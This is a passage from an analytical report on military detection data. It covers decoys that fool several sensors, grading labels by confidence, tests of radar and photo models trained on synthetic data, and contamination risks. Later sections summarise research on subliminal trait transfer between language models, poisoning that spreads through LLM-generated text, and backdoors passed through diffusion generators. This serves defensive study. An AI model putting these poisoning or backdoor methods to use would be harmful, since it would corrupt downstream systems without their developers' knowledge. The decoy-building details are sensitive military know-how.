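A decoy that looks right on a daylight camera may look wrong in infrared or on radar. In June 2021, USNI News reported that public tracking data showed a British destroyer and a Dutch frigate approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol, while webcams showed both ships moored in Odesa. According to the *Military Review* article, spoofing one type of sensor achieves little against an opponent who can quickly combine several.

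Suppose an army has 1,000 daylight images labelled "launcher", of which 800 show real launchers and 200 show decoys. Analysts compare each image with an infrared recording of the same object and discard it if the heat pattern looks wrong. The check removes 90 percent of the decoys but also 5 percent of the real launchers. That leaves

200 × 0.10 = 20 decoys and 800 × 0.95 = 760 real launchers,

or 780 images in all. The share of decoys falls from 20 percent to 20/780, or about 2.6 percent, at a cost of 40 good images.

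Those 40 images are unlikely to be a random selection. A launcher that has stood all night with its engine off may be as cold as a dummy, so the check would tend to discard images of launchers in that state. A detector trained on the rest could learn that launchers are warm, and an opponent could then hide one by leaving it parked. Keeping the doubtful images in a separate group would preserve the only examples of cold launchers.

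Many objects will have no second recording. A drone with two cameras can film a launcher in daylight and infrared at once, but a radar satellite may not pass until the launcher has driven away. Ukraine's archive includes daylight and infrared footage, but it is unclear from public descriptions whether the archive links recordings of the same object.

### When a decoy fools both sensors

Infrared can expose a decoy only if its maker has not imitated the heat of real equipment. In the 1999 Kosovo war, Serbian forces built dummies from wood, canvas and plastic sheeting, put old household heaters in them and burned tyres or fuel to imitate warm engines. According to the Modern War Institute, NATO aircraft wasted hundreds of precision weapons on them. Defense One reports that Chinese companies now sell inflatable, full-size radar vehicles with moving parts, and camouflage that works against cameras,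 infrared and radar. UNITED24 Media describes engineers working on decoys that give off false exhaust smoke and radio or radar signals.

If all 200 decoys in the example have convincing heaters, the infrared check will remove them no more often than it removes real launchers. It discards 10 decoys and 40 real launchers, and the decoys still make up 20 percent of what remains. The result is not much better if only 160 have heaters:

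| Decoys that also fool the infrared check | Images kept | Decoys among them | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 780 | 20 | 2.6% |
| 160 of 200 | 916 | 156 | 17.0% |
| All 200 | 950 | 190 | 20.0% |

The last two results are worse than they look, because every remaining image now carries the note "confirmed by infrared", and a developer who trusts that note may skip further checks. The army could also only measure the 90 percent detection rate on decoys it already knew about, which are likely to be the cruder ones.

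Ryan and Singer cite a principle that the CIA named after the British wartime scientist R. V. Jones. Deception becomes harder as the victim gains more channels of information. But the more of those channels the deceiver controls, the more likely the victim is to believe the deception. The number of sensors therefore matters less than whether the enemy could have prepared for each of them. The most useful signs are those that are hard to imitate, such as deep tracks from a heavy vehicle or film of a launcher firing.

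Combining sources can also introduce errors. Geist and Blumenthal note that software for combining many sensors relies on built-in assumptions and approximations, which an opponent might exploit. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* describes a case in which the US military nearly boarded a Chinese merchant ship after an AI system with access to signals intelligence and public data led analysts to believe the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran.

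Sensors are not much help when everything in a scene is real except its apparent purpose. In 2024 Ukraine sent a large force to the Sumy region, apparently to defend it, and then used the force to attack Kursk. Cameras, infrared and radar would all have confirmed the troops and vehicles, but the label "defensive deployment" would still have been wrong.

### Later evidence

Later events can reveal whether a filmed object was real or a decoy. A real launcher may drive off, fire, or burn with its fuel and ammunition, while a dummy may collapse into canvas and splinters. Crews who recover a crashed drone can see whether it carried a warhead.

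Ukraine's drones recorded about 820,000 verified strikes in 2025, according to Macaulay (2026), in *How Ukraine is transforming its battlefield data*. But verifying that a drone hit its target does not necessarily establish what the target was. To correct a label, an analyst needs a close view of the wreck, and even that can be ambiguous, because a real launcher may not explode if it is empty and an opponent can put a fuel can inside a dummy to make it burn.

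Strike footage also covers only objects that were attacked. Pilots who recognise a poor decoy will probably leave it alone, so convincing decoys will be overrepresented in the footage. The share of decoys among struck objects is therefore a poor estimate of the share of decoys in the archive. Choosing images at random and investigating each one thoroughly would give a better estimate, but it takes much more work.

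Ukraine delays releasing its data to protect soldiers. The delay could also help catch staged scenes, because it gives analysts time to attach the results of a strike to an image before any company trains on it. The ministry has not said whether analysts do this.

### Labels that record doubt

An archive can grade an image instead of simply accepting or rejecting it. NATO intelligence staff grade each report with a letter from A to F for the reliability of its source and a number from 1 to 6 for the credibility of its content. Provenance supports only the source grade, so a signed frame from a trusted drone could get an A for its source and still get a 6 for its content, which means that nobody can judge whether the content is true.

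The infrared check in the example allows finer grades. When it works as intended, 760 of the 780 images that pass show real launchers, so each can be labeled "97 percent launcher". Of the 220 that fail, 180 show decoys and 40 show real launchers, so each can be labeled "18 percent launcher". Training on these labels keeps all 1,000 images, including the cold launchers, and the detector learns to be less confident about objects that resemble the doubtful ones.

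These percentages depend on how common decoys are, so an enemy can make an old grade wrong by deploying more decoys, even if they are no better than before. The record should therefore keep the evidence behind each grade, such as "shape seen by daylight camera; heat pattern normal; no strike footage", so that analysts can recalculate the grade.

### Relabelling after a discovery

Advocates of traceability can fairly reply that an archive needs good records most when a deception has succeeded. Suppose all 200 decoys had heaters, so that 190 of the 950 remaining "launchers" are false. Troops then capture a field with several inflatable launchers still in it. The provenance record lists every frame filmed there while the decoys were in place, and 70 of the 950 images show those decoys. Analysts sign new entries that change those labels to "decoy", which leaves 120 decoys among the 880 images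 still labeled "launcher", or 13.6 percent.

Analysts may also find a flaw in the captured decoys, such as a heater that warms the cabin but not the wheels. If they use it to find 90 more decoys, 30 remain undetected among 790 images, or 3.8 percent. The corrected images are also valuable because they show convincing decoys with reliable labels. Without a record of place and time, the analysts would have had to search by appearance, which the decoys were built to defeat.

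If staff delete the location and time when they anonymise footage, nobody can search for the field where a suspected decoy was filmed. A ministry can solve this by keeping the full record and giving companies only a reference number for each frame. Buyers of commercial collections may have less information. Enabled Intelligence, which sells labelled footage from Ukraine, has not disclosed where it got the footage, according to Kyiv Post. A customer who suspects a decoy would have to rely on the company to ask whoever filmed it.

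Ukraine's central archive could spread one wrong label to dozens of companies, but the ministry could also correct that label in one place, because no company holds its own copy of the footage. The ministry would still need to know which models were trained on the old label, and the companies would have to retrain those models and update the drones that carry them.

The record gives no reason to relabel it until someone discovers the deception. An army may capture a decoy within days, or it may never learn that a launcher it filmed was made of rubber. If an adversary reserves a radar mode for war, there is no recording to relabel, so the correction has to wait until someone first records that mode.

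## Whether models trained on synthetic data work on real sensor data

Advocates of synthetic data propose simulating what no sensor has recorded, such as a wartime radar mode or a new kind of decoy. This helps only if a model trained on simulated examples also works on real recordings. Published tests suggest that such models often do, though seldom as well as models trained on enough real examples, and that training on both kinds of data usually works better than training on either alone. Almost all of these tests used ordinary vehicles in fair conditions, so they are weaker evidence about fog, jamming and decoys.

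### Measuring the reality gap

The reality gap is the difference between synthetic and real data that makes a model trained on synthetic data do worse on real data. To measure its effect, researchers train one model on synthetic data and another on real data, then score both on real recordings that neither was trained on. If the model trained on synthetic data scores 70 percent and the other scores 90 percent, the gap lowers the score by 20 percentage points.

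A developer with a few real images usually cares more about whether adding synthetic ones would help. To find out, the developer has to train another model on both. If that model scored 93 percent, the synthetic data would be worth having despite the 20-point gap.

Radar researchers mostly report accuracy, the share of test images for which the network identifies the vehicle correctly. Each image is a small crop around one vehicle, so accuracy does not measure how well the network would find vehicles in a wide scene.

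Detectors have to find vehicles as well as name them, and researchers score them by average precision. Suppose the test photographs contain four T-72s. A detector draws five boxes labelled "T-72" which, from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. Precision is the share of the boxes so far that are right, and at the three right answers it is 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4. The detector missed the fourth tank, which counts as zero, so

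average precision = (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4 ≈ 0.69.

The mean average precision, or mAP, is the average of this figure over all the vehicle types.

A detector's box counts as correct only if it overlaps the true box enough. The overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If the true box is 100 by 50 pixels and the detector's box is the same size but 20 pixels too far right, they share 4,000 pixels and cover 6,000, so the overlap is 0.67. A common version of the metric, mAP50, requires an overlap of at least 0.5. A stricter version averages the results for ten minimum overlaps from 0.5 to 0.95.

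Scores from different studies are difficult to compare because some test sets are much easier than others. A score of 80 is hard to interpret without a baseline model's score on the same images.

### SAMPLE and the first high scores

The US Air Force Research Laboratory released a radar dataset called SAMPLE in 2019. It contains about 1,300 pairs of images, according to *Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024). Each pair has a real image of a vehicle and a simulated image from the same angle. Some of the real images come from MSTAR.

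The radar's wavelength was about 3 centimetres, so even an open hatch could change the image. *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset* describes how the makers adjusted the doors, hatches and equipment on their 3D models to match photographs and notes from the original trials. They wanted to remove these differences so that researchers could study others, such as the simulated ground, which had no rocks, plants or slopes. Despite this matching, a network trained only on the simulated images did far worse on real images than one trained on real images.

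*Bridging a Gap in SAR-ATR* (Inkawhich et al., 2021) showed that better training could recover most of the accuracy lost when networks trained on simulated images are tested on real ones. An ordinary network trained on SAMPLE's simulated images correctly identified 63.8 percent of the real vehicles. The researchers added random noise to the images, switched off random parts of the network during training, and trained it to be slightly less certain of its answers. Accuracy rose to 91.1 percent, and averaging several networks brought the best results to almost 95 percent.

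Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux (2022), in *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models*, objected that this test was too easy. An army would seldom have an exact 3D model of the enemy vehicle, with every hatch in the right position. SAMPLE's makers had also shifted each real image so that the vehicle was in the same position as in the simulated one, which requires already knowing which vehicle it is.

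Camus and colleagues at the French company Scalian undid the shifts and added T-72s and BMP-2s that carried different equipment. The best of the 2021 methods then scored 49 percent. Randomly shifting the training images raised this to 66 percent.

### Radar models built from imperfect copies

The French team then tried a harder version of the task, using 3D models from the internet. The bulldozer model was 30 centimetres too long and had its blade raised instead of on the ground, and the simulation treated a log on the back of an anti-aircraft vehicle as metal. MOCEM, a simulator that Scalian develops for the French defence ministry, produced 21,600 images of ten vehicles, viewed from every half degree around the circle and at three heights. The test set was 3,203 real images from MSTAR.

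The methods from 2021 scored at most 54 percent here. Camus and colleagues reached 75 percent and removed their techniques one at a time to see what each contributed. An ordinary network scored between 19 and 24 percent, depending on how bright the simulated ground was. Randomising the vehicle's position, the ground, the sensor noise and the resolution raised accuracy to 50 percent. Adversarial training, which makes small changes to each training image to confuse the network as much as possible, raised it to 67 percent. A larger network added nearly 7 points, and averaging predictions added the rest.

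Randomising the settings other than position added 7 points compared with the best fixed ground brightness and 25 points compared with the worst. A developer without real images would not know which brightness was best, so part of the benefit of randomisation was not having to guess.

*Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (Camus, Houssay and colleagues, 2025) compares two simulators using the same 3D models. MOCEM searches a vehicle for shapes that reflect radar strongly, such as plates and corners, and calculates each reflection with a formula. Salsa, a newer program, follows rays as they bounce off the vehicle and the ground. Models trained on MOCEM data scored 80.6 percent, those trained on Salsa data 86.4 percent, and those trained on both 87.9 percent. The combination presumably helped because the two programs make different simplifications.

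The latest study, *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (Camus, Monteux and colleagues, 2026), varied the ground under the vehicles, because radar waves bounce between a vehicle and the soil around it. Models trained without these bounces scored 77.9 percent on real test images, compared with 79.4 percent for perfectly flat ground and between 82.3 and 86.4 percent for nine kinds of rough ground. Training on all nine gave 86.5 percent, or 87 percent when the team averaged five networks. The mixture was therefore as good as the best single surface, which the team could identify only from the real test scores.

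| Year | Synthetic training images | Real test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | SAMPLE, closely matched to the real vehicles | SAMPLE, shifted to match | 91%, or almost 95% with several networks |
| 2022 | SAMPLE | SAMPLE, unshifted and with unfamiliar versions of two vehicles | 49%, or 66% with random shifts |
| 2022 | 21,600 from MOCEM | 3,203 from MSTAR | 75% |
| 2025 | 21,600 from each of two simulators | 3,203 from MSTAR | 88% |
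| 2026 | 21,600 views from Salsa, with nine kinds of ground | 3,203 from MSTAR | 87% |

### How good is 87 percent?

Networks trained on real MSTAR images often score 95 percent or more, so the gap still looks like at least 8 points, but those networks were trained and tested on the same individual vehicles, on the same ground. When Camus and colleagues trained a network on one real T-72 in 2022 and tested it on others with different equipment, its accuracy fell from 93 to 72 percent on T-72s and from 80 to 68 percent on BMP-2s.

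Their network trained only on simulated images scored 77 percent on T-72s and 80 percent on BMP-2s, better than the network trained on real data scored on unfamiliar vehicles. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the network trained on real data was an older design without the randomisation or adversarial training. With the same improvements, it might well have scored higher than the network trained on simulated images.

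Shaya found that a network can identify most MSTAR vehicles from the ground around them, which is another reason to distrust the highest scores for real data. A network trained only on simulated ground cannot learn which patch of a real field goes with which vehicle, so its 87 percent score is more likely to come from the vehicles themselves.

However, the French team has developed its methods against the same 3,203 images since 2022, so it may have chosen settings that happen to suit those images. In their 2025 paper, Camus and colleagues report similar results in a blind test on other vehicles and another radar, but give no scores. The errors also matter more for some vehicles than for others. In the main test, the network mistook about a fifth of the T-72s for T-62s, an older tank of similar size and shape.

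### Rendered and generated photographs

In real photographs, light, weather, paint and background vary in more ways than a 3D scene usually covers. At TNO, Heslinga and colleagues trained a detector on 12,000 rendered images of 15 vehicle types and tested it on 449 real photographs. Its mean average precision (mAP) was 0.338, which they considered too low for practical use. Adding two real photographs of each type, 30 in all, raised the mAP to 0.559, and adding 24 of each type raised it to 0.762.

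A later TNO study, *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain*, used the same 449 test photographs to compare rendered images with images from a diffusion model. Each synthetic set had 150 images per type, or 2,250 in all. When the researchers combined sources, they repeated the smaller sets so that each source made up an equal share of the training data. They trained every detector three times and averaged the mAP50 scores, shown here as percentages:

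| Training data | With 8 real photographs per type | With 24 real photographs per type |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 62.9 | 83.1 |
| Generated only | 48.8 | 57.7 |
| Real and generated | 70.9 | 85.9 |
| Real and generated from 3D outlines | 76.0 | 88.2 |
| Real and rendered | 77.8 | 87.9 |
| Real, rendered and generated | 79.1 | 88.4 |
| Real, rendered and generated from 3D outlines | 82.7 | 89.3 |

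A model trained on rendered images alone scored 26.6, much lower than one trained on generated images alone. But when the researchers added each kind to eight real photographs per vehicle type, the rendered images raised the score by 15 points and the generated ones by only 8. This is probably because the diffusion model had learned each vehicle from those same photographs and tended to produce front views, while the 3D models supplied views that the photographs lacked. The generated images helped more when outlines from the 3D models fixed the vehicle's pose.

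The benefit of rendered images shrinks quickly as real photographs become available. Adding 16 real photographs per type, or 240 in all, raised the score from 62.9 to 83.1, while adding 2,250 rendered images raised it to 77.8. An army that can get those 240 photographs should probably do that first and then add the rendered images.

The eight-photograph results also depended on more real data than the column shows, because the researchers used another ten real photographs per type to decide which version of each detector to keep. A developer with only eight could not have done this. Most of the photographs show vehicles close up, and the gains came mainly from naming them correctly, so the study is weak evidence about finding small, distant tanks.

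### How much synthetic data to add

*Synthetic Data for Target Acquisition*, a West Point study, used 508 real images for training, mostly drone pictures from Ukraine, and 183 others for testing. Adding either 1,254 frames from a game engine or 810 generated images to the training set improved the results by roughly 10 percent, to scores of 0.700 and 0.719 respectively. Training on synthetic images first and real ones second worked almost as well as mixing them, but the reverse order brought no significant improvement, probably because the model lost some of what it had learned from the real images.

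More synthetic data can also make a detector worse. In *Data augmentation for vehicle detection with diffusion-based object inpainting*, Snel, Eker and colleagues (2025) started with 1,000 real drone frames containing 27,447 cars but only 417 buses. They replaced cars with generated buses, trucks or vans and kept the number of training steps the same.

Doubling the number of buses raised the average precision for buses from 12.5 to 17.7 percent. Adding ten times as many generated buses as real ones gave 16.8 percent, and adding twenty times as many gave 12.4 percent, no better than the baseline, with large differences between runs. The results were worse for vans, where adding twenty times as many generated vans as real ones lowered the average over all vehicles from 23.7 to 15.4 percent.

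Snel and colleagues suggest that training repeated the same 1,000 backgrounds too often, and that vans look so much like cars that the extra examples made the detector more likely to confuse the two. In one of their tests, adding generated vans raised the share of cars misclassified as vans from 2 to 6 percent. A military detector could have the same trouble with two similar types of tank.

These results do not support a single best ratio. Equal shares worked well in TNO's tests with 15 vehicle types, and a quarter worked best in the camouflage experiment by Stein and colleagues. A developer has to test several ratios on real images kept out of training, then use different images for the final score.

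### Infrared and sonar

Heslinga and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which Westlake and colleagues trained a model to recognise ships using only synthetic infrared images. The model achieved high precision and recall (the share of targets found) on real images. They also cite a 2024 finding by Spell and colleagues that real and simulated infrared images together worked better than real images alone for detecting vehicles and people. Ships and vehicles in those collections may have been easier to simulate than a tank whose temperature changes with its engine and the weather.

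TNO also trained a network on its roughly 1,000 simulated sonar echoes from dummy bombs and 400 to 500 real echoes from other things on the seabed. The researchers tested it on 87 real views of the dummies and 153 other real echoes.

The results depended on how the researchers presented the echoes to the network. With ordinary sonar images, the network did almost as well on the real dummies as on simulated ones. When the researchers instead plotted the strength of each frequency against the viewing angle, it did much worse on the real dummies. The published results are curves instead of single scores, and the researchers had no network trained on real dummies for comparison. But the test shows that the same simulation can be good enough for one kind of input but not for another.

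### Why realistic looks may not help

Camus and colleagues found it difficult to tell their simulated radar images from real ones by eye, whichever of the two simulators they used, but network accuracy differed by almost 6 points between the simulators. A network may depend on details that people overlook.

Standard measures of image quality can also miss important differences. Snel and colleagues compared a general image generator with a version adapted to drone footage, and these measures showed no difference between their images. But when the researchers added five times as many generated trucks as real ones, images from the general version raised the score for trucks by 0.5 points, while those from the adapted version raised it by 5.9.

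A detector can work well on real images even if it represents them differently from rendered ones, as long as it learns the same distinctions between vehicles from both. Heslinga and colleagues trained a detector on rendered images and 24 real photographs per vehicle type. Its internal features still clearly separated rendered images from real ones, but it recognised the real vehicles well.

Extra physical detail is worth simulating only when it affects those distinctions. In the 2026 study by Camus and colleagues, Salsa took about seven hours to make the training set with one ray per square millimetre, and about seven minutes with one per square centimetre. The faster setting gave slightly better accuracy, about 85 percent. With one ray per 1,000 square centimetres, the simulation lost so much of each vehicle's shape that accuracy fell to 42 percent.

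By contrast, a small improvement in imitating the sensor seems to have helped. A strongly reflecting corner of a tank rarely lies at the exact centre of a pixel, so the French team began simulating images on a finer grid before reducing them to the radar's resolution. The team credits this change with raising accuracy in its MOCEM results from 75 percent in 2022 to about 81 percent in 2025.

Another approach uses real images to make synthetic ones more realistic. Camus and colleagues describe earlier radar studies in which a second network learned to do this, and models trained on the refined images scored almost 95 percent. But the refining network needs real measurements and could not refine vehicle types that were not in its training data, so it can't be used for a new enemy vehicle, which is what an army most needs to simulate. Real recordings of the surroundings are easier to get, and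 *Training Deep Learning Models with Hybrid Datasets for Robust Automatic Target Detection* (2024) places simulated vehicles in real radar scenes.

Researchers disagree about how to use a few real images of the target. The French team thinks they are more useful for adjusting and checking the simulator than for training. At TNO, adding two real photographs per vehicle type to the training set greatly improved results. The disagreement may come from the kind of sensor, because a vehicle's shape determines much of its radar image, while a photograph also depends on paint, dirt and light.

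### Fog, smoke, jamming and decoys

The results so far support using synthetic data for rare vehicles, but the strongest argument for synthetic data is that it can cover conditions nobody recorded. To test this, researchers would have to add synthetic fog or decoys to the training data and score the model on real fog or decoys.

The best evidence is for fog, but it comes from civilian driving. The 2017 study *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* tested its models on 101 real foggy driving scenes and found that training with synthetic fog improved the results. The test set was small and consisted of colour photographs. Fog affects infrared images differently, and a tank may be much farther from the camera than the cars in a driving scene.

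The West Point study did not measure performance in smoke separately. Some of its real images show tanks partly hidden by smoke, but its synthetic images contained little smoke because realistic smoke took too much work and computing power to generate. The improvement of roughly 10 percent therefore came mainly from other kinds of variety. TNO's generated photographs included dust and haze, but the researchers did not report separate scores for dusty or hazy test photographs.

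The experiment by Stein and colleagues comes closest to answering this question for camouflage, but its 69 test images of multi-spectral camouflage were too few to show reliably whether more synthetic examples helped.

Camus and colleagues (2026) found that training a radar network on nine kinds of ground made it about 4 points more accurate on unfamiliar ground than training it on one kind. But this result is less convincing than it looks, because they measured it on simulated images, altered slightly to stand in for the gap between simulation and reality. The real images came from MSTAR, where, as far as the researchers know, the vehicles all stood on the same field, so these images could not be used to test the network on other ground. On them, the network trained on the mixture of grounds scored no better than the one trained on the best single kind.

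None of the French radar studies, TNO's vehicle studies or the West Point study measured whether training on synthetic jamming or decoys improved results on real jamming or decoys. Snel and colleagues mention jamming only as a reason for a drone to detect vehicles without sending video to an operator. MSTAR contains images of real vehicles but not of dummies built to resemble them. Armies may have run such tests in secret, but these public results give a buyer no measured evidence that a detector trained on simulated rubber tanks will recognise real rubber tanks.

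### A test that would settle it

The most useful test set would be real recordings made under controlled conditions. For the infrared detector, an army could return to a range like the one where it filmed the T-72. It would film tanks and other vehicles in clear air, smoke and fog, along with decoys of each type, some with heaters and some without. It would know what every object was, though it might have to wait weeks for fog. To test the effect of jamming, the army could fly the same routes with the jammer on and off.

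Researchers would then train four detectors for each condition and test them all on the same real recordings. For fog, the training sets would be:

| Training set | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Real images in clear air | Baseline |
| The same images plus synthetic fog | Measures the total benefit |
| The same images plus an equal number of synthetic images in clear air | Shows how much of the benefit comes simply from having more images |
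| The same images plus a few dozen real images in fog | Shows whether a short field trial would have worked as well |

The researchers should train all four detectors for the same number of steps and repeat each run several times. The test recordings should come from different days, places and individual vehicles than the training images. Otherwise, a detector could do well by recognising a particular tank or field. They should also test every detector in clear air, in case training with fog has made it worse there.

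A detector should be scored on both the share of decoys it labels as tanks and the share of real tanks it labels as decoys, because a detector that labeled everything a decoy would get a perfect score on the first measure. A separate team should build the test decoys without showing them to the people who make the synthetic images, because an enemy would not share its designs.

The set also has to be large enough. If a detector misses 20 percent of the vehicles in 69 independent images, the margin of error is

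1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 / 69) ≈ 0.09,

or about 9 percentage points either way. With 400 images it is about 4 points. These have to be 400 separate scenes.

Publishing the whole set of recordings would let an opponent study which decoys work. An army could instead release a few samples and run developers' detectors on the rest, as NIST did in TrojAI.

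## Whether synthetic data brings contamination of its own

Generating data in-house prevents an enemy from placing decoys in front of the camera. Deng considers synthetic data less prone to poisoning than field recordings, which often come from distant or uncontrolled places, but accepts that a skilled attacker could still slip altered examples into it. The comparison is fair for file tampering, but a simulated scene also depends on what its makers believe about the enemy, and a generative model depends on training data that an enemy may have had access to.

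### Guesses about enemy equipment

To render a new enemy launcher, a designer needs its dimensions, its surface materials and the places where it gets hot. If nobody has captured one, this information has to come from parade photographs, satellite pictures, intercepted signals and sales brochures, all of which an opponent can manipulate. For example, the launcher might appear on parade with a large panel that its crews remove in the field. The designer would copy the panel, and a detector trained on the rendered images would learn to use it to identify the launcher.

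An error in a 3D model appears in every image rendered from it, whereas a rubber decoy launcher contaminates only the frames that show it. The errors in Camus and colleagues' 3D models, for example, recurred in all 2,160 views of each affected vehicle. The label on a rendered image accurately records what the designer put in the scene, but the scene is only a guess at what the enemy's forces look like.

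Domain randomisation helps if the designer already doubts a detail. For example, the designer could show the launcher with the panel in half the images and without it in the rest. Randomisation does not help with a detail that everybody takes for granted, which is the kind a good deception produces.

### Shortcuts from the renderer

Deng warns that sophisticated models often learn to exploit small differences between a simulation and the real world. Besides lowering scores, this reality gap can give a model clues to the answer.

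Suppose an army has 1,000 real frames of tanks and no footage of decoys, so it renders 1,000 decoys. A network can separate the two groups perfectly by using traces of the renderer, such as edges that are too clean. A network that does this will also score 100 percent on test images from the same collection. In the field, every frame comes from a real camera, so the network will classify every decoy as a tank.

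Adding rendered tanks only partly solves the problem. Traces of rendering no longer prove that an object is a decoy, but an image without them still always shows a tank. The army could train the detector to tell tanks from decoys on rendered images alone, and use the real frames only to train it to find vehicles. Filming some real decoys would be better.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

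Generative models can pass on faults that are much harder to see than a clean edge. In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported an effect they called "subliminal learning", in which one language model picks up a trait of another from data that seems unrelated to that trait.

Feng, Springer and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026). They told a "teacher" model that it loved cats and asked it to continue lists of random-looking numbers. Software discarded any answer that contained anything but numbers. They then trained "students", fresh copies of the same base model, on the remaining lists without the instruction about cats. After training on 25,800 lists, one student named the cat as its favourite animal 87 percent of the time. Another, trained on the same lists by a different method, did so 3 percent of the time.

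The first student's method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, keeps the model's weights fixed and trains a small correction to them. For a table of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers, while the smallest LoRA correction has 8,000. Developers often use LoRA because it takes little compute.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, had concluded that the effect was a fragile by-product of this method. They found that it disappeared with full fine-tuning and depended heavily on context. One student mentioned wolves in 8.9 percent of its answers before training. After training, it did so in 50.4 percent when the test began with the same standard instruction as its training, but in 12.9 percent without that instruction. Feng and colleagues agree that full fine-tuning usually shows no effect with modest amounts of data, but they found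 that it can pass on the trait with far more. Because the effect is sensitive to context, testers could miss a trait by phrasing their questions differently from the training data.

### Whether the two models must share a base

The original experiments suggested that teacher and student had to start from the same base model. A simplified calculation shows why this matters. Suppose the teacher got its trait through a small change Δ to its weights, and the student starts from the same weights without that change. On any prompt, their outputs differ by roughly JΔ, where J measures how sensitive the output is to each weight. A training step of size η that pulls the student's output towards the teacher's changes the student's weights by about ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

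Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η|JΔ|²,

which is never negative. Each step therefore moves the student towards the teacher's trait or leaves it where it was, even if the prompt is about numbers. A student that starts from other weights has different sensitivities, and the guarantee disappears.

Later experiments show that a shared base makes the effect much stronger but is not necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many small students on number lists and compared them with control students whose teachers had no special preference. When teacher and student shared a base, 97 percent of the students favoured the animal more than any control did, with a median rise of 35.3 percentage points among them. When the two models had different starting weights and were trained on their text in a different order, 19 percent did, with a median rise of only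 0.8 points. A few of these students still changed much more, by up to 61 points. However, the strongest transfers between different models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability.

Tang and colleagues also examined what carries the trait. They replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers drawn in the same proportions, preserving only how often the teacher used each number. A filter that searches for the word "cat" would find nothing in such data. In one family of small models, 40 to 92 percent of the effect remained, but in another only 5 to 36 percent.

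Ordinary prose can carry a preference too. In experiments by Feng and colleagues, a teacher model favoured, for example, the United Kingdom while answering everyday questions. Filters removed every answer that mentioned it, and an AI judge told what to look for removed subtler signs. The student models still acquired the preference, sometimes even when their base model differed from the teacher's. Other researchers later found that people and AI judges could often spot traces of the preference in the remaining text, so careful reading offers some protection.

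An army that uses one language model to write practice intelligence reports to train another has some reason to choose the two models from different families. The risk to an infrared detector is less clear, because these studies dealt with language models and mostly with harmless preferences for animals.

### Poison in generated text

When someone deliberately poisons a model's training data, little of the poison usually reaches the synthetic text the model generates. In *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on data that was 2 percent poisoned, then asked it ordinary questions and collected the answers as training data for another model. With conventional attacks, at most 1.1 percent of the answers contained the poison, and usually far fewer did, because people seldom ask about the poisoned subject. It came up in at most 0.24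 percent of the questions in the public question sets the team examined.

This protection may not hold for an army. If 0.1 percent of general questions concern enemy armour, only about ten of 10,000 answers will be on that subject. But a developer who wants practice reports about enemy armour will ask about it 10,000 times, and poison on that subject could then affect every answer.

Liang and colleagues also designed poison to appear in answers to unrelated questions. Although it made up only 2 percent of the original data, it often appeared in more than half of the synthetic samples, and in one test in 88 percent. The team then tested a filter that checks for sudden changes in how predictable a text is. It caught 87 percent of the poisoned training samples in the crudest version of the attack but only 29 percent in a disguised version, and wrongly flagged about 14 percent of clean samples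 in both cases.

### Poison in generated images

Image generators can pass a backdoor to a classifier even when every picture looks normal and has the right label. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Chain Backdoor*, trained a diffusion model on small photographs in which one class contained a hidden trigger. The model reproduced the trigger in its own pictures of that class. Classifiers trained on those pictures gave the attacker's chosen answer for about 60 to nearly 100 percent of images with the trigger, depending on its type.

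The attack was much weaker when Lu and colleagues used simple fine-tuning on Stable Diffusion, a widely used public generator. In one test it worked only 2.5 percent of the time, because the generator compresses images and smooths away fine detail. A more elaborate kind of fine-tuning made the attack much more effective, so smoothing is not a dependable defence.

Aiken, Branco and colleagues (2026), in *TEMPO-Diffusion*, studied a similar danger with road signs. In their scenario, a developer downloads a generator from a public site to enlarge a training set, and the generator secretly corrupts some images of a chosen class. The developer gives the generator no trigger and sees nothing unusual in its other classes. Classifiers trained on the generated images inherited the backdoor.

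TNO's generator of military vehicles also started from a general diffusion model. Nothing suggests that anyone had tampered with that model, but TNO's own photographs were a tiny part of the finished generator's training data. The American ban on AI from named adversary states would not catch poisoned data that an outsider had planted in a trusted company's training set.

### When every count looks normal

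Poisoning a generator can also change which features appear together in its output. Mohus, Li and Yang (2025), in *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning*, altered the link between two features in a generator's training data without changing how often either appeared. In tests on two generators, the altered link carried over into the generated images, and image quality stayed about the same.

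Take 1,000 images, half showing tanks and half trucks, with snow in half of each group. After poisoning, they might look like this:

| | Snow | No snow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Trucks | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

The totals are unchanged, so an inspector who counts tanks and snowy scenes separately finds nothing wrong. A correlation score that runs from −1 to 1 has risen from 0 to

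(0.4 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.1) / 0.25 = 0.6,

and a detector trained on the images will learn to treat snow as evidence of a tank.

An inspector could check every pair of features, but 100 features make 4,950 pairs, and Mohus and colleagues point out that an attacker can choose features that nobody has labelled. A renderer offers better protection, because the designer can sample the vehicle and the weather independently and then compare the results with the settings. An archive that nobody has tampered with can also link a vehicle to the weather if most of its winter footage comes from one tank unit, so checking for such links is worthwhile even when nobody suspects an attack.

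### Losing rare cases

In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that a model could degrade badly when developers repeatedly trained it on the output of its own earlier versions, which they called model collapse. *Governance Implications of Synthetic Data in the Context of International Security*, Mantellassi's report for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, describes it as a model forgetting the distribution of its original data.

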